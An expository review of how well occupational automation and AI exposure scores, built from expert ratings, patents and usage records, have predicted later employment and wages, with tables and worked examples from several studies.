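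In *Behind those headlines*, written for a general audience, Coelli and Borland (2019) presented the predictions as "anything but accurate" over the six years since 2013. That goes further than their test, which showed only that the probabilities added nothing to an older method. The probabilities could still have been right about which jobs would do badly.

The OECD's own test gave the scores more support. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Georgieff and Milanez tracked employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using the kind of risk scores that Nedelkoska and Quintini had built for the OECD. Employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and 18 percent in low-risk ones. Yet total employment rose in every country, and it rose more in countries that started with higher average risk. Less educated workers were concentrated in high-risk jobs, but their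 employment rate did not fall, largely because there were fewer of them by the end of the decade.

So the ranking had some value, but the alarming interpretation of it did not. Even the ranking's success is hard to attribute to automation, because high-risk jobs are often factory and clerical jobs that were also declining for other reasons, such as import competition. Georgieff and Milanez also compared growth across risk groups, which is an easier test than Coelli and Borland's.

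In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to US employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. Occupations with high and moderate probabilities again did worse than those with low ones, though wages rose in all three groups. The period includes the pandemic, which hit restaurants and shops much harder than offices for reasons unrelated to automation.

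### A score without a date

Frey and Osborne's estimate has no date attached, which limits what any back-test can prove. They gave cashiers a high probability of automation. If the number of cashiers then stayed the same for five years, there could be several explanations. Machines might be unable to do the whole job, or they might be able to but most shops haven't bought them. Shops might also have bought the machines, grown, and hired more people for the remaining work. The employment figures would be the same in each case, so they cannot refute a claim about what machines could do.

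These tests can refute the use that others made of the probabilities. Coelli and Borland list studies that used them to predict job losses in Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan, South Africa and elsewhere, including a World Bank report covering 40 developing countries. A score that adds nothing to a four-way classification over five years is of no use to anyone planning five years ahead, whatever turns out to be true by 2050.

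Ratings tied to a date are easier to test. Duckworth and colleagues asked their experts about technology that already existed in 2019, so a researcher can now look for products that do the rated tasks, without waiting for jobs to disappear. If nobody sells a system that does a task the experts rated as fully automatable, the rating was probably too high.

Massenkoff and McCrory recall that an older, well-known attempt to score jobs by the risk that firms would move them abroad marked about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs had grown healthily ten years later. They add that the US government's occupational forecasts have been right about the direction of change but have added little to extending past trends. Predicting better than past trends do is a sensible minimum standard for exposure scores too, and few back-tests apply it.

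### Patents and the jobs they resemble

Patent scores have done better at picking out occupations that later shrank. Webb's tests on robots and software followed US occupations over the three decades from 1980. The comparison is between an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and one three-quarters of the way up:

| Technology | Employment share within the industry | Wages |
|---|---|---|
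| Robots | 9 to 18% lower | 8 to 14% lower |
| Software | 7 to 11% lower | 2 to 6% lower |

Comparing jobs within an industry rules out the general decline of, say, textiles as an explanation for the result. But equal exposure was associated with quite different losses for the two technologies, so a researcher cannot apply the figures to a third. Webb nevertheless applied the historical pattern to AI, on the stated assumption that it would hold, and predicted that AI would narrow the gap between high and low earners while leaving the top 1 percent unaffected.

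Some of the software losses may belong to factory automation, which Webb's software score matches better than it matches office programs.

Kogan and colleagues used confidential earnings records to follow individual workers as well as occupations. In their 2021 paper, workers whose jobs resembled new breakthrough patents later had lower earnings, and the losses were larger for older, less educated and more highly paid workers. New technology reduces the value of the experience with older methods that had earned some workers high pay.

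Their 2023 paper repeated the exercise with the two scores that separate routine from non-routine tasks. Exposure to labour-saving patents was associated with lower earnings and more job loss for everyone. Exposure to labour-augmenting patents was associated with losses mainly for older and highly paid workers, even though the occupation as a whole employed more people and paid more in total wages. An occupation can therefore gain while many of the people already in it lose, and an occupation-level back-test would show only the gain.

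In the longest test, *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues linked patents to more than a century of US census data on occupations, starting in 1850. Three of them had worked on the earlier studies with Kogan. Because no official task lists exist for most of the period, they had a language model with web search list the tasks of each occupation in each decade. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two were among the 5 percent most similar task-patent pairs.

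For each occupation, they calculate the mean exposure of its tasks and the concentration of that exposure. Concentration is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how unevenly exposure is spread across tasks. For example, consider two invented jobs with ten tasks each. In the first, each task is close to 5 percent of new patents. In the second, one task is close to 50 percent and the others to none. Both jobs have a mean exposure of 0.05, but concentration is 0 for the first and 0.0225 for the second. Workers in the second job can hand over the exposed task to the technology and spend the time on the other nine, whereas workers in the first have no less exposed task to switch to.

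| One standard deviation more of | Employment after 10 years | Employment after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | 11 to 14 points lower | 21 to 24 points lower |
| Concentration, at the same mean | 6 to 7 points higher | 8 to 13 points higher |

These effects are large, but exposure accounts for only a small part of the variation in occupations' growth rates, which differ widely (the standard deviation over a decade is about 75 percent). When Schmidt and colleagues leave out concentration, the ten-year loss is about half as large. Jobs with more exposure also tend to have more concentrated exposure, so a simple average mixes the harmful effect of exposure with the helpful effect of concentration. Nearly all the scores described so far have this problem, because they average over tasks and ignore how exposure is spread among them.

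Inventors respond to wages, so the labour market could be driving the patents. Schmidt and colleagues try to rule this out by predicting patents in one field from earlier breakthroughs in others. For example, advances in information storage led to later advances in computing that had little to do with the pay of the clerks whom computers replaced. The estimates hardly change, which makes this explanation less likely.

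The relationship varies by period and type of task, however. It is absent between 1880 and 1920, possibly because early factory technology complemented labour or because census job titles were unreliable. Exposure of mental tasks was associated with job growth before the 1960s and with job losses afterwards. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people shows no clear link to employment at any time. Hindsight could bias the language model's task lists, because a model describing a 1900 job in 2025 has been trained on text about which trades vanished.

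### How occupations can shrink while employment grows

All of these studies compare occupations with one another. A comparison of that kind cannot show what happened to employment as a whole, as two invented economies make clear:

| | Clerks | Advisers | Total | Clerks' growth minus advisers' growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both economies at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 | |
| Economy A later | 90 | 130 | 220 | −40 points |
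| Economy B later | 50 | 90 | 140 | −40 points |

A regression across occupations gives the same estimate for both economies, because clerk employment fell 40 points behind adviser employment in each, even though one economy gained 20 jobs and the other lost 60. Schmidt and colleagues call this the "missing intercept" problem and say that their estimates identify only relative shifts between occupations.

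When the number of patents useful to an industry grows faster, employment rises across all the industry's occupations, by 17 to 20 points over two decades for each standard deviation of patent growth. In the fullest 20-year estimates, the direct loss from mean exposure is 15 points and the industry gain is 20. An exposed occupation in a fast-innovating industry would then grow about 5 points more than an average job elsewhere, compared with 20 points more for less exposed occupations in the same industry. The exposed occupation would gain workers but make up a smaller share of the industry's employment.

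Mann and Püttmann avoided the problem differently, by comparing places. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and assigned each one the automation patents of its industries, weighted by each industry's share of local jobs. They then followed the share of adults in work over seven five-year periods between 1977 and 2011. Someone who loses a job in a car plant and finds one in a hospital nearby still counts as employed, whereas an occupation-level study would record only a loss among car workers.

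Employment rose in areas where more automation technology became available. A one-unit increase in the automation index, which is less than the usual gap between areas in the top and bottom quarters, raised the share of adults in work by 0.36 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the average five-year increase. In an area with 100,000 adults, that is about 360 more people in work.

All of the employment gain came from outside manufacturing. Overall manufacturing employment did not change measurably, but makers of machinery, computers and transport equipment lost jobs, while no service industry did. Areas with many routine factory jobs gained less, and in the 5 percent of cases with the most such jobs, manufacturing employment fell. Gains in total employment were significant only until the mid-1990s, and manufacturing losses appeared in the 2000s.

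Wages did not change on average, but the effect varied with an area's mix of jobs. The estimates imply that pay would rise by about 5 percent in an area with no routine jobs and fall by about 10 percent in one where every job was routine service work. Real areas lie between these extremes, and only about 4 percent of them had enough routine service work for the effect on pay to be negative.

Non-automation patents were associated with lower employment. Mann and Püttmann suggest that this is partly because chemical and drug companies, which own many of these patents, often patent to keep competitors out. If so, patents can affect jobs without any technology reaching a workplace. Their findings are also more positive than those of most research on robots, and they attribute the difference to that research's narrower focus on factories.

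### The regression behind "current diffusion"

Meindl and colleagues tested their 4IR score by comparing job growth in 704 US occupations from 2012 to 2018 with the number of 4IR patents close to each job. They did this separately for patents from 1982, 1992, 2002, 2007 and 2012, and their estimate of a 10-to-20-year delay comes from comparing the results.

The simplest regression, with 1992 patents as the only predictor, has a coefficient of −0.17 and explains 2.8 percent of the variation in job growth. Because 0.17 squared is also close to 2.8 percent, both variables appear to be in standard deviations. If so, an occupation one standard deviation above average in 1992 patents had job growth about 0.17 standard deviations below average. The effect is statistically significant but small.

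The table shows results for each of the five patent years. The columns with controls adjust for education and industry, so they compare occupations that need similar schooling and are in similar industries. Fit is the adjusted share of variation that the regression explains.

| Patent year | Coefficient, no controls | Coefficient, with controls | Fit, with controls | Fit, with controls and squared score |
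|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −0.23 | −0.15 | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 1992 | −0.17 | −0.13 | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| 2002 | −0.07 | −0.10 | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| 2007 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| 2012 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 8.8% | 10.3% |

Education, industry and wages on their own, without any patents, already account for 8.3 percent. Patents add at most 3.4 points.

The 1992 patents fit best only in the last column. In both simpler versions, the 1982 patents have the largest coefficients and the best fit. Since 1982 is the earliest year in the comparison, those results don't show where the effect peaks. With controls, the coefficients for the five years lie between −0.09 and −0.15, each with a standard error of about 0.05. I doubt the data can distinguish a delay of ten years from one of thirty.

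The last column includes the score and its square, which lets the relationship bend. Meindl and colleagues added the square because McKinsey's automation estimates had shown a curved relationship with 4IR patents. With industry and education also included, the coefficient on the 1992 score itself shrinks to −0.05 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The coefficient on the square is −0.11 and clearly is. If *z* is the number of standard deviations above average, then

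predicted growth = −0.05 × z − 0.11 × z²

| Exposure, in standard deviations from the average | Predicted growth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| −2 | −0.34 |
| −1 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −0.16 |
| +2 | −0.54 |

The jobs that grew fastest had roughly average exposure to fourth industrial revolution (4IR) patents, while both highly exposed jobs and those with hardly any 4IR patents did badly. Meindl and colleagues summarise the result as a negative, concave relationship. The curve is well supported, but once the regression allows for it, the data cannot establish that the most exposed jobs did worse than the least exposed ones. Meindl and colleagues describe the exercise as giving an initial idea of the pattern and call for confirmation with data on individual workers.

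There may also be no delay at all. In 1976 only 12 percent of the matched patents were 4IR patents, and those from the 1980s probably mostly concerned computing and record-keeping. Occupations close to them would be the clerical jobs that have been shrinking for decades. A 1982 score might then predict well because it identifies jobs already in long decline, not because inventions from 1982 reached offices in 2012. Controlling for each occupation's earlier growth, as Schmidt and colleagues do in some of their tests, would help separate the two explanations.

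Either way, the result fits badly with the name Meindl and colleagues give their score. If patents filed in 2012 showed which technology had already spread by then, they should be the best guide to job growth over the next six years, but with controls they are the weakest of the five. Meindl and colleagues write that the gap "may reflect the time between invention and technology diffusion". If so, a count of new patents comes about two decades before diffusion and cannot also measure "current diffusion".

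A technology may be in wide use long before employers cut jobs because of it. Showing this would require records of adoption, which the regression does not include.

If the 20-year delay is correct, the method could be used differently. A count of 1992 patents would indicate what was spreading through workplaces after 2012, and a count of 2006 patents would do so for 2026. Patents from 2015, the last well-covered year, would bear on jobs in about 2035. But this works only if the delay is known, and the studies disagree on it. Mann and Püttmann find effects within the same five-year period, while Kogan and colleagues find the largest effects after five to 20 years. Schmidt and colleagues find losses that keep growing as the period lengthens and level off only after about five decades.

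### Three scores and the same job advertisements

The back-tests so far differ in their periods, countries and methods, so a gap between two results may have nothing to do with the scores. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo, 2022) avoids this problem by testing three scores on the same data, which cover nearly all US job vacancies posted online from 2010 to 2018. Two of the scores, the Felten index and suitability for machine learning, are based on expert judgement, and the third is Webb's AI-patent score.

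"Artificial Intelligence and Jobs: Evidence from Online Vacancies" scored each workplace by the mix of occupations it had been hiring before AI took off. Workplaces with more exposed staff later posted more advertisements for people with AI skills, a sign of adoption. They also cut back on other hiring and changed the skills they asked for. The cut in other hiring appeared with the Felten and Webb scores but was much weaker with the score for suitability for machine learning.

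Although the Felten and Webb scores correlate weakly with each other, both identified workplaces that behaved in this way. The rating did at least as well as the patent score at finding adopters, which is evidence against a simple division in which patents measure diffusion and ratings measure only potential. When Acemoglu and colleagues moved from workplaces to whole occupations and industries, they found no detectable effect on employment or wages.

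European data from the same decade show the opposite relationship. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2024) studied 16 countries from 2011 to 2019 and found that occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment, especially occupations with many young and skilled workers. The share of exposed occupations fell in very few countries. Exposed jobs are mostly professional ones, and professional employment was growing anyway, so part of the increase may not be due to AI.

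Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, help to reconcile the workplace and occupation results. They used workers' CVs and firms' job postings to identify firms that adopted AI during the 2010s. Employment in exposed occupations fell relative to other occupations, but the adopting firms became more productive and hired more people overall, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A score that captures only the first effect will overstate job losses even if it ranks the occupations perfectly.

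### Young workers since ChatGPT

Generative AI spread faster than earlier technologies, and researchers had begun to test scores against employment within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which reports the result that attracted the most attention, uses records from the largest US payroll software provider. Its scores come from the GPT-4 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues and a measure of Claude use from Anthropic's index.

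They found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. For example, if the number of young workers fell by 6 percent in exposed jobs and rose by 8 percent in other jobs, the ratio would be 0.94 / 1.08, or 0.87, a 13 percent relative fall. More experienced workers in the same occupations had no similar decline, and *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) notes that wages adjusted little.

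The 13 percent figure controls for shocks to each firm, so a company-wide hiring freeze cannot explain it, but a shock to one occupation across many firms could. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped at about the time ChatGPT appeared, which would have affected junior programmers with or without AI. The difference between younger and older workers doesn't rule out this explanation, since a hiring freeze hits new entrants hardest.

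Massenkoff and McCrory used a different source, the US government's monthly household survey, and their own observed exposure score. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no exposure. Unemployment in the two groups has moved similarly since late 2022. The survey could detect gaps of about one percentage point or more, so it would show a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed, from 3 to 6 percent, but not a rise to 3.5 percent.

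Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment because it identifies people who want work and cannot find it. Unemployment figures may miss the effect on young people, because graduates who never find a first job often have no previous occupation on record and some stop looking. They therefore also measured the monthly rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The rate stayed at 2 percent for unexposed jobs but fell by about half a percentage point from 2024 for the most exposed jobs. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, job starts in exposed occupations were 14 percent lower than in 2022, a difference that is only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among people over 25.

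TechInformed reports that the first version of the chart showing this reversed the labels of the two groups, and that Anthropic corrected it three days after publication.

The exposed workers earn 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them have graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed, who include cooks and bartenders. Anything that favoured restaurants over offices after 2022 would therefore look like an effect of AI. Massenkoff and McCrory also point out that young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to education.

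Their study also compares observed exposure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment forecasts for every occupation from 2024 to 2034. Forecast growth is 0.6 points lower for every ten-point increase in observed exposure. The feasibility ratings of Eloundou and colleagues alone show no such relationship, so records of use seem to contain information that the ratings lack. But the check uses forecasts rather than actual employment, and the forecasters may have lowered their figures for programmers after reading about the same AI tools.

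| Study | Exposure score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-4 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues; Claude use | 13% relative fall in employment at ages 22 to 25 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Observed exposure | No clear change in unemployment; 14% fewer job starts at ages 22 to 25 |
| Broady and colleagues | Copilot use | Employment and wages grew in highly exposed occupations, 2019 to 2024 |

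The first two results support each other less than they appear to. The employment data are independent, since one set comes from payrolls and the other from a household survey, but the scores overlap because observed exposure also combines the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues with records of Claude use. If those sources exaggerate the exposure of programmers, both studies will too. Yin and Ogut's experiment suggests that this is a real risk, because its estimated effect on employment changed with the choice of platform data.

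Evidence from outside the United States points to smaller effects, with del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reporting effects of less than 1 percent in Denmark. On online freelance platforms, by contrast, demand for writing, translation and other skills that AI can easily replace fell by 20 to 50 percent. Freelance clients can switch to a chatbot quickly, while employers have contracts with their workers and often have other work for them. Both findings concern people's responses in the technology's first few years, and neither depends on an occupation-wide average.

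None of the studies in the table uses a patent-based score. If the lag of five to 20 years that Kogan and colleagues found also applies to patents filed in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, those patents would have their largest effects on jobs between 2028 and 2043.
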